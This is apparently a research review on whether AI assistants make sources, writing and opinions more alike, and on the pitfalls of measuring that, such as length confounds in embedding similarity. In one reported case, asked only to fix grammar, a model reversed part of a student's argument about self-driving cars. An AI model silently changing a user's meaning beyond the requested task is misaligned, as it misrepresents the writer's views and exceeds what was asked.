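Studies disagree about whether AI answers draw on a narrower range of sources than ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues compared five AI search systems with Google on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the websites that Google's AI Overviews used were not among the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were not in the top hundred. The AI systems also used slightly more obscure websites, with 81–86% of them among the million most visited, compared with 89% of the sites in ordinary results.

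A wider search didn't lead to broader answers. The AI systems covered 71–78% of the concepts that the researchers identified for each query, and the first page of ordinary search results covered 78%. Ordinary search did better on vague or ambiguous queries, where a list of links can cover several meanings.

Huang and colleagues found a narrower range of sources, at least for GPT-4o-mini. The model cited a median of three sources per answer, while a page of Google results has nine or ten. Encyclopedias and reference sites made up 27.3% of its citations, compared with about 10% of ordinary results, and it almost never cited social media. Wikipedia appeared in 49% of its answers and on 81% of ordinary results pages, but those pages listed it among many more alternatives.

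For news, the evidence points towards concentration. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compares AI citations with visits to the same outlets in 77 countries, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration. It reports that citations were more concentrated than visits in 67–86% of countries, depending on the AI system. But visits include those from people who type in the address of their usual newspaper, so this doesn't show that AI answers are narrower than search results.

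Two other studies measure how concentrated assistants' citations are, but don't compare them with search. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations, 9% of them to news, and found that a few outlets received most of the news citations. Models from different companies favoured different outlets, so their users should still see somewhat different sources. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the share of citations going to the 25 most cited websites ranged from 16% for Microsoft's Copilot to 32% for Perplexity.

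Citations probably affect publishers more than they affect what people read. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits. Users of ordinary search rarely look far down the page either, so a page of ten results doesn't mean that people read ten sources. The wording of the summary is likely to matter more than the links under it.

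### Writing with an assistant

People who never use an assistant still read what others write with one. Several experiments have tested whether this writing is more alike, by asking some people to write with a model's help and others without it.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Essays were less varied with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The difference came mainly from InstructGPT's text, while the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as they were without the model. This matches the book reviews, where most of the loss of variety also appeared after pretraining.

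Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas more highly, but those stories were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help but could not have noticed its effect on the group's stories. Other researchers have since re-analysed the data.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked people in India and the United States to write about subjects connected with their own culture, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. An average measure of similarity would not show that one group's writing changed more than the other's.

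These experiments all used models that companies have since replaced several times, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. Even a small effect on each text could matter if a large share of what people read comes from the same few assistants.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and 12 of the 55 didn't use it at all. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, so the model probably didn't cause the whole difference.

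Their second test avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments and the students' revisions. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then used embeddings to compare the revisions. The students made small changes in many directions. All three models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar.

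Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less varied, and that they ended up in an area of the embedding space that no human essay had occupied. A uniform shift would not explain the loss of variety, because moving every essay by the same amount in the same direction leaves the distances between them unchanged. In one supposed grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed part of a student's argument about self-driving cars by changing "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

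This test shows what happens when someone accepts every change. In practice, people can reject an edit or ask for another, and the students might well have noticed that their argument had changed. The effect is therefore likely to be smaller on what people publish than on the model's drafts.

### When the same answer is right

Some of this similarity is desirable, since everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI search systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. Four got them all right, and Google's AI Overviews made one error, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. An HHI close to 1 is a good result on a test like this.

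The same argument can apply to harder tasks. Wu and colleagues also compared human and AI solutions to 100 easy problems from a programming competition. The models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, were more than twice as accurate as people, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Their correct solutions also used a narrower range of algorithms and looked much more alike. Most users would gladly accept that similarity in exchange for better programs, but Wu and colleagues also point out that programmers at many companies could end up with the same security flaw.

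Similarity is harder to defend where other answers would be just as good. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often give only a few standard answers where many would be valid. Because the standard answers are valid too, a test of accuracy wouldn't detect the problem.

Questions with several good answers seem to be more common than questions with only one. Jiang and colleagues sorted short English messages to GPT-4 and counted 26,070 requests that allowed many different answers and 8,817 that did not. The argument that there is only one right answer would then apply to about a quarter of these requests. But the larger group includes requests to explain a concept, where the facts should be the same for everyone even if the examples and wording could differ. Thousands of students can safely read similar explanations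 of photosynthesis, but it's more of a loss if they all get the same interpretation of a novel.

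## Measuring whether a society's writing is converging

Nobody can run the co-writing experiments on a whole society, so researchers track large collections of text over time. They use five main measures, each of which can change even when people's writing is no more alike than before.

| Instrument | What it captures | What can fool it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated share of AI-assisted text | How much text a model wrote or edited | Detector errors, and assisted texts that still differ from one another |
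| Excess frequency of marker words | The spread of words that models overuse | Fashion, news topics, and writers who delete well-known markers |
| Spread of writing complexity | How much texts differ in vocabulary and sentence structure | Changes in text length |
| Mean pairwise cosine (H) | The average similarity of all pairs of texts | Text length, shared topics and unsuitable embeddings |
| Vendi score | The number of effectively distinct texts | The same weaknesses in the embeddings |

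### How much text models write

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They used the detector Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted a page as showing signs of AI writing or editing if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of the pages met that threshold. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

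The higher figure is less certain, because only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code and those pages aren't a random subset. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also estimated about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025. But the two estimates are for dates about a year apart, and both rely on detectors from the same company.

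Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most were easy cases that neither flagged. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.5% of them, and that just under two-thirds of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when the true share was probably close to zero. The upward trend is much more reliable than the classification of any one page.

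Estimates for other kinds of writing are similar. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites studies estimating that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with AI assistance, as was roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by the end of that year.

The share of assisted text doesn't show how much more alike a whole collection has become. If a is that share, the average similarity of two texts picked at random is

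S = a² × S(AI, AI) + 2a(1 − a) × S(AI, human) + (1 − a)² × S(human, human)

Dolezal and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.0701 among AI-assisted websites and 0.0526 among human-written ones. Suppose 35% of sites are assisted. If an assisted site and a human-written one are as similar as two human-written ones, the overall average is 0.0547, 4% higher than if every site were human-written. If their similarity is halfway between 0.0526 and 0.0701, the overall average is 0.0587, or 12% higher. So even when a third of new text comes from models with repetitive output, the effect on the whole collection can be fairly small.

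### Words that models overuse

Researchers can also look for words such as "delve" that models use more often than people do. Suppose earlier trends suggest that a word should appear in 1% of abstracts, but it appears in 6%. If models caused the excess, people used them for at least 5% of abstracts, and probably more, since an abstract written with a model's help may not contain the word.

The result depends on how researchers choose the words. If they pick the ones that became more common after 2022, they are bound to find an increase. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoided this by asking a model to complete news sentences from 2020–21. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini got the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences, and Juzek compared its endings with the real ones. Each word's score was

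LPR = ln(share of the model's endings with the word / share of human endings with the word)

with a small adjustment for words that never appeared in the human endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Its score is 5.75, which means the model used it about 314 times as often.

Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 highest-scoring words appeared in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Their use rose by 15.1% on average, while use of words that the model and people had used equally often fell by 4.5%. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, so the model seems to overuse words with similar meanings even in unrelated languages.

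This is good evidence that words that models favour are spreading, but weaker evidence of homogenization. The English list includes "revolutionize" and "conservationist", which could become more common because of what is in the news. Juzek also didn't measure whether articles had become more similar to one another. A newspaper's vocabulary can even become more varied when a rare word becomes more common.

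Marker words also go out of date as developers change their models and writers learn which words look suspicious. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 25.7 typical AI words per 10,000 in the first half of 2024 and 26.0 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of .com pages with signs of AI writing rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes became about twice as common. Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that AI writing had levelled off. A marker word also doesn't prove that a model wrote the sentence, because people may pick up the words themselves. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study in which words typical of models became more common in unscripted speech.

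### The spread of writing complexity

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured style without a list of words. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features:

- the chance that two words picked from the text are the same
- the entropy of its vocabulary
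- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They then calculated the variance of these scores across texts. A low variance means people write at a similar level of complexity, whether that level is high or low.

The study covers more than 880,000 texts and is best known for finding that having models rewrite texts reduced this variance by 21–50%. But about 778,000 of these texts belong to a separate analysis of trends over time. The main rewriting test used 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT, half of them Reddit stories and half research abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

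#### What happens when a model rewrites a text

GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro each rewrote both kinds of text twice, once to rephrase them and once to improve their grammar and syntax, which gives twelve comparisons. The variance fell significantly in ten of them. The significant drops ranged from about 18%, slightly outside the headline range, to as much as half when Llama rephrased the stories. The variance also fell in another comparison, but that could have been due to chance. It rose by 23% when Llama corrected the abstracts.

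The effect also depended on the kind of writing. In speeches from the US Congress, variance fell by 23–58%. In a small collection of essays responding to news articles, none of the six changes was significant.

Rewriting largely preserved the content. The embeddings of the original and rewritten versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers judged 20 pairs to be nearly identical in meaning. Embedding similarity could still miss changes that matter to the writer, because a long essay can keep nearly the same embedding after an edit reverses one of its claims, the way Claude Haiku reversed the student's argument about self-driving cars.

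Sourati and colleagues also tested whether software could still predict writers' traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, after their texts had been rewritten. They trained classifiers on the original texts and applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell on every trait. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The classifiers also more often predicted that writers were older, male or Democrats. But some of the drop in accuracy may come from the test's design. If a model changes everybody's style in the same way, a classifier trained on the old style will make mistakes even if the differences between writers remain.

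#### Trends since ChatGPT

For the trend analysis, Sourati and colleagues used Reddit stories and arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024, and local news articles from the website Patch up to November 2023. For each source, they estimated the trend in monthly variance before ChatGPT's release, any jump at the release, and any change in slope afterwards.

After the release, variance declined faster in the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but it didn't drop suddenly in either. The abstracts had been converging since 2018, and their decline in variance became nearly three times as steep. Variance in the Patch articles did drop suddenly, and its later decline only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

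Sourati and colleagues also tested whether changes in the amount of AI text predicted later changes in variance, and found that they did for Reddit and arXiv but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile, because the model used the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, and only 24 months in the series came after ChatGPT's release. Their detector, Binoculars, may also have missed some AI text, since it had particular trouble with Claude's writing when Dolezal and colleagues tested it.

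Text length could affect both parts of the study. A 100-word text with 70 different words has a ratio of 0.7. If the writer adds another 100 words, only 40 of them new, the ratio falls to 110/200, or 0.55, even though the style hasn't changed. If people start writing texts of more similar length, their scores will tend to become more similar too. The complexity score doesn't correct for text length.

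The rewriting tests are the stronger evidence because the model's edits were the only change. They show what would happen if people accepted whole rewrites from these older models. The trends cover what people actually published, but they can't show how much of the change came from models.

#### Forty-four years of conference papers

Such trends are easier to judge over a longer period. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 archival papers from 44 meetings of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Words became longer and the prose harder to read, but the change began before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who compared only 2020 with 2025 might have attributed the whole change to AI. Kosch and colleagues think that language models sped up an older trend.

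Vocabulary became more varied, even on measures designed to be unaffected by length. That doesn't rule out homogenization, because papers could each use a wider range of words and still become more alike. The most direct test measured how much phrasing different papers shared. This began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level by 2026. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which may have had some effect. Marker words also became less common after peaking around 2024. At least in this field, the convergence in phrasing doesn't seem to have lasted.

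### Comparing every pair of texts

Embeddings make it possible to compare texts with one another directly. If x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of n texts, each scaled to a length of 1, the mean pairwise cosine is

H = (sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

This is the same average as intra-list similarity, but taken over texts by many people (the sum counts each pair twice). For three texts with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the pairs have similarities of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so H is 0.47.

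Calculating H is quick even for millions of texts, because it doesn't require comparing every pair. If s is the sum of all the embeddings, H equals (s · s − n)/(n(n − 1)). For the three texts, s is (1.6, 1.8), s · s is 5.8, and H is again 2.8/6, or 0.47.

This shortcut also explains the measure's main weakness. Anything that all the embeddings have in common adds to s, including features unrelated to meaning. Suppose the embedding model appends a third number, 3, to every embedding, giving (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (0.6, 0.8, 3). After scaling, H is 0.95, although the texts differ in the same ways as before. If the third number rises to 4 because the texts are longer, H rises to 0.97, and the texts appear to have converged.

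#### The Vendi score

Sets of texts with the same average similarity can also differ in how that similarity is arranged. If four texts form two pairs of identical copies, with nothing in common between the pairs, H is 1/3, because two of the six possible pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have a similarity of 0. H is also 1/3 for four different texts that each have a similarity of 1/3 to all the others.

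Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score separates these cases. It starts with a table of the similarities between all the texts, divides every entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how the variety divides among independent directions. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. The two pairs of copies score 2, while the four partly similar texts score about 3.5. The score works like the count of equally common claims that Wright and colleagues used, except that similar texts count as partly the same. But it can't correct for bad embeddings, and in the last example about text length it would falsely show a loss of variety.

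#### Petitions before and after a writing tool

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest study of convergence on a real platform. It examines a Change.org tool that drafts a petition from a short description. In October 2023 the site launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus and colleagues subtracted the change in Australian petitions from the change in the other three countries, which removes trends common to all four countries, including the general spread of ChatGPT.

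Access to the tool raised H among petitions from the same week and country by 0.056, from an average of 0.240. By the study's estimate, over half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated. The median petition became 49% longer, and its language became more complex. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles.

The vocabulary within a typical petition also became more varied, even as different people's petitions became more alike. Human raters thought the writing was better, but petitions were no more likely to get ten signatures or a comment within a month.

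The comparison with Australia makes it fairly clear that the tool caused the rise in H. The rise is harder to interpret, because the tool also made petitions much longer. If longer texts have more similar embeddings, length alone could explain some of the rise.

### When a change in length looks like convergence

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be by re-examining an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million comments, posted from 2019 to 2025 on two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu had found that comments by right-leaning users in the conservative forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while those by left-leaning users in the liberal forum changed much less. The reported rise in H was 0.0081 above the earlier trend.

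The study had averaged embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to judge whether texts are similar. In these embeddings, two random comments had a similarity of 0.924. A single direction, like the third number in the example above, accounted for 99.9% of H.

Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The writers and topics stayed the same, but H rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times the size of the reported break.

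Real comments had also changed in length. Right-leaning users in the conservative forum averaged 109 words per comment in 2019 and 61 in 2022, after which the length stabilised. H fell as comments became shorter. A trend line fitted to those years predicted that H would keep falling, so when comments stopped shrinking, H stayed above the line and people seemed to be converging.

#### A placebo made of random comments

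To find out how much of the result could be due to comment length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month. This kept the lengths in each month but scrambled the topics, authors and politics. They reran the original analysis on the replacement comments, and did the whole procedure 50 times.

The difference between the two camps was 0.0089 in the real sample and averaged 0.0072 in the placebo, so length alone reproduced 81% of it. For right-leaning users, the placebo series had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one. Random comments of different lengths might also differ in content, so Liu and Shu ran a simulation that cut comments from one fixed pool to the observed lengths. The simulation reproduced 78% of the difference.

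Their main correction divides comments into five bands by word count, calculates H within each band and averages the results. With this measure, neither camp shows a break at ChatGPT's release. The difference between the camps is no longer significant with DeBERTa or either of two models trained to compare texts, mpnet and BGE. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the difference is zero to two decimal places.

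The corrected series still isn't completely flat. When Liu and Shu estimated the earlier trend from 2021 and 2022 only, every group they followed drifted above it in later years, with right-leaning users in the conservative forum drifting least. They suspect something specific to each forum caused this, because left-leaning and right-leaning users of the same forum tended to move together. Two years is also a short period for predicting the next three. Their data are stronger evidence against the reported difference between the camps than against any convergence at all.

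#### The same mistake in the other direction

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites that have lost some activity to ChatGPT. Liu and Shu sampled 575,000 answers from eight of the sites, covering 2018 to March 2024. On the two technical sites Super User and Unix & Linux, H with DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1, so the change in answer length alone reproduced all of the apparent convergence. This time answers had become longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other.

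After correction for length, none of the three embedding models showed the technical sites becoming more homogeneous. An average increase of only six words was enough to produce a highly significant result, and few researchers would think to check for such a small change.

#### Convergence before ChatGPT

The corrected data do show one large change on Reddit. Liu and Shu measured the squared distance between the average comment from the left and the average comment from the right. Between 2019 and 2022, this fell by almost 90% in the conservative forum and about 70% in the liberal one. It then stayed flat in the conservative forum and rose slightly in the liberal one. The two camps' comments became more alike, but they stopped doing so before ChatGPT's release, and nobody tested why.

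Changes in who was writing also affected measured similarity. Corrected similarity among right-leaning users in the conservative forum fell between 2019–20 and 2021–22, but less than a third of the fall came from unrelated comments becoming less alike. The rest came from a few prolific users and busy discussions no longer dominating the forum.

### Shared topic or shared voice

Texts about the same event have similar embeddings even if their writers disagree and use different styles. Liu and Shu tried to separate the effect of a shared topic from that of a shared voice. For each week, they found the direction in the embeddings along which that week's comments were most concentrated, and treated it as the dominant topic. They then removed that direction and measured how similar the comments still were.

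The dominant topic explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity between different discussions in the liberal forum, and 44% in the conservative one. Liu and Shu also chose 30 political events in advance, including impeachments and elections. Similarity rose in the week of an event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. After they removed the dominant topic, the remaining similarity didn't rise.

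One of the largest spikes in the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A study that simply compared the years before and after ChatGPT would count that week as part of the AI era. The method for separating topic from voice is rough, because a week can have several major topics and a single direction may also capture some style. Liu and Shu present it only as a demonstration of the problem.

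Under the participatory theory of democracy, a rise in H caused by an election could even be welcome. It would be more worrying if everyone described the election in the same words.

### A correction that reverses a real effect

When embeddings all point in much the same direction, researchers often correct this by centering them, which means subtracting the average embedding from each one. They then rescale each result to a length of 1, which is called renormalizing. Liu and Shu tested this on the 293 short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where access to ideas from GPT-4 had made people's stories more alike.

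The original effect remained with raw embeddings from all three models, even DeBERTa. Writers were randomly assigned, and both groups wrote under the same conditions and at the same time, so neither conditions nor timing could explain the effect. The assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and when Liu and Shu controlled for length in the DeBERTa analysis, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

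After centering and renormalizing, the effect reversed with all three models: the assisted stories appeared more varied than the others because they were closer to the average story. Suppose that, after centering, two assisted stories are at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and two unassisted ones are at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3). The assisted stories are only 0.2 apart, compared with 0.6 for the others. But renormalizing stretches the assisted stories to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the closer pair appears more different, with a similarity of −1 compared with 0.6 for the unassisted pair.

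The squared distance between each text and the average of its group doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same embedding from every text leaves the distances unchanged. With that measure, Liu and Shu found the original effect again.

### Which findings need another look

Liu and Shu recommend these checks for any study that uses embeddings to measure homogenization:

- Report how similar random pairs of texts are, and how much of H comes from a single direction in the embeddings.
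- Use an embedding model trained to compare texts.
- Compare texts of similar length, and prefer measures that don't renormalize after centering.
- Run the length-only placebo and print its result next to the main one.
- Estimate how much of the change comes from people discussing the same topic.
- Repeat the analysis with several embedding models and several starting dates.
- Run it on artificial data with no real change, to see how often it raises a false alarm.

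Their own time-series test failed the last check. It found a significant break in 10–15% of simulations with no effect and no change in length, when the rate should have been about 5%.

Most of these checks need little extra work, and the placebo reuses embeddings that the researcher already has. A better embedding model isn't enough on its own. BGE was trained to compare texts, but its H still rose from 0.452 to 0.612 when Liu and Shu lengthened the Reddit comments from 10 to 150 words. H changed very little with mpnet.

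Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenization or diversity, and rated ten as having at least a medium risk of this error. The risk was concentrated in studies that used unsuitable embeddings or compared different periods. None of the 14 studies that compared groups at one time, using embeddings from a commercial service or a model trained to compare texts, received such a rating. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgment, and a study at risk may still be right.

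Liu and Shu name the petition study as one of those exposed to the effect of length. Comparing with Australia can't remove that effect, because only the countries with the tool saw the sudden increase in length. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, since Liu and Shu didn't test the OpenAI embeddings the study used. The placebo test would settle the question, and Corpus and colleagues already have the data for it.

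Dolezal and colleagues' finding about the web needs similar checks. They found that websites had more similar embeddings in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). But both measures could have risen over time for unrelated reasons, and the researchers didn't adjust similarity for text length. Topic could also explain the result. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages in 2026, but only about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. If companies use models mainly for marketing, AI-assisted pages will resemble one another partly because they have the same purpose.

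Sourati and colleagues could adapt the placebo to their complexity scores, which don't use embeddings. They would replace each text with a random one of the same length from any month, recalculate the variance and see how much of the trend remains. Text length affects the marker-word studies less because they count words relative to the total, but topics can still skew their results.

### Style, content and a better record

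The evidence for convergence is stronger for style than for content. In most of the rewriting tests, models made texts more uniform in complexity while largely preserving their meaning, and Juzek found words that models overuse spreading through the news in many languages. But even for style, the results conflict. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the number of short letter sequences that websites shared, and shared phrasing at CHI returned to normal.

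The web study is the main evidence that ideas across a large body of text have become more alike, but its result could partly reflect length or topic. The petition result could reflect a standard format as much as standard ideas. Liu and Shu's corrected results for Reddit and Stack Exchange don't show that assistants leave content unchanged, because Liu and Shu measured whole forums without knowing who had used a model. A few assisted comments among thousands would barely affect the average.

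A reliable monitoring series would sample the same kinds of writing in the same way every month, going back to well before 2022. It would compare texts of similar length by different authors and limit how much any one person contributes. Researchers would keep the embedding model fixed, since a change of model could look like a change in society, and occasionally recalculate the whole series with another model. They would also need to archive the texts, because embeddings alone can't show whether people shared a topic, a phrase or an opinion.

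The series should report style and content separately. Researchers could measure style by tracking complexity and shared phrasing, and content by counting the distinct claims or arguments that people make about the same subject. Even measuring a trend well wouldn't establish its cause. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress the difference between change that machines cause and change that would have happened anyway. Telling the two apart requires a comparison group. Staggered launches like the one at Change.org provide one, and companies could create more by introducing writing tools in a few randomly chosen regions first.

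## Measuring whether opinions are converging

People can write alike and still disagree, so researchers have to ask them what they think. Many experiments have done this after changing a social media feed or giving people an assistant to talk to. Changes to feeds have barely moved political opinions, while an assistant can move them a lot in one conversation. Few of these studies measured whether people's opinions became more alike, and their results conflict.

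Texts are an especially poor guide to opinions when a model helps to write them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person could edit that version. People edited only 23% of these versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. They also saw those writers as more alike on 22 of 29 traits, such as how confident they seemed. Both sets of paragraphs represented the same people's views, so anyone who judged opinions from the texts could have wrongly concluded that opinions had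 converged.

### Average and spread

Suppose five people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their answers are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The average is 50. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average:

SD = √((30² + 15² + 0² + 15² + 30²)/5) = 21.2

The table shows what happens to these numbers when the five people change their minds in different ways.

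| Change | New answers | Average | Standard deviation | Average distance from 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 21.2 | 18 |
| Everyone gains 10 points | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 60 | 21.2 | 20 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way towards 60 | 28, 40, 52, 64, 76 | 52 | 17.0 | 14.8 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way towards 50 | 26, 38, 50, 62, 74 | 50 | 17.0 | 14.4 |

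If all five people gain 10 points, a study that reports only averages would show a large effect, although they disagree as much as before. If they all move towards 60, it would show a small effect, and if they all move towards 50, it would show none, although the spread falls by a fifth in both cases. An assistant that drew everyone a little closer to its own answer would narrow the spread in this way.

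The last column measures extremity, or how far people are from the middle of the scale. Researchers studying polarization sometimes report it, but it isn't a substitute for spread. When everyone gains 10 points, extremity rises and the spread stays the same.

Whether persuasion brings people together depends on who moves in which direction:

Var(after) = Var(before) + Var(change) + 2 × Cov(before, change)

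Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance between people's starting opinions and the changes in those opinions, which is negative if people who start low tend to rise and people who start high tend to fall. If people change their minds in ways unrelated to where they started, the covariance is zero and the spread increases, so a very persuasive assistant could leave a society more divided than before.

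The survey scale can also create apparent convergence. If all five people gained 30 points but could not answer above 100, their answers would be 50, 65, 80, 95 and 100, and the standard deviation would fall to 18.6. Following only the people who began with extreme answers is another mistake, because some of them gave an unusually extreme answer by chance and will give a milder one next time, whatever happens in between. Comparing the spread of everyone's answers with that of a control group avoids this.

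Many experiments instead measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. People can grow fonder of their opponents without agreeing with them, or the reverse. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's political views but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they thought their opponents should be treated.

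### Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook

The largest of the feed experiments took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how one-sided people's feeds were. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one in five users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

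The researchers then spent three months ranking like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Those sources supplied 36.2% of the content in the altered feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources from the other side supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7%. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

Surveys after the election showed no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and how consistently people took their own side's positions. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points on the scale in the example above. They also estimated 272 effects for particular kinds of user, and none was significant.

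One likely reason is that Facebook shows people little politics. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and people in the control group saw an average of 267 items a day, so perhaps 18 of those were political. If the trial reduced the like-minded share of political posts as much as it did for the whole feed, people saw only about three fewer like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding like-minded content could polarize people even if removing it doesn't make them less polarized.

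None of the eight measures was a measure of how spread out opinions were. Extremity, the average distance from the middle, comes closest, but it could stay the same even if people converged on a fairly extreme position.

### Videos and news

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across three experiments, 7,851 people answered a survey. A week later, they watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations at a time. One version of the site mostly recommended videos on the same side as the video just watched, while the other recommended an equal mix of both sides. The version affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but it had little effect on their opinions.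 But each person watched at most five videos in a single sitting, so the experiments can't rule out a gradual effect over months or years.

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial on YouTube itself, which studied 2,142 frequent users for a month. For some of them, the researchers played videos from a politically balanced set of news channels in the background, so that YouTube's algorithm would respond as if the person had watched them. YouTube then recommended more news, these users watched more of it, and both the recommendations and the viewing became less one-sided, particularly for conservatives. But the extra news had no effect on affective polarization, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their support for democratic norms.

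A small Swiss study, *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* by Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, seems more encouraging. It analysed 151 people who used a news app for five weeks. A control group saw the newest articles first, a "narrow" group saw articles popular with people who shared their politics, and a "diverse" group saw articles from across the political spectrum. Afterwards, the diverse group agreed more strongly than the control group that they could relate to opinions different from their own.

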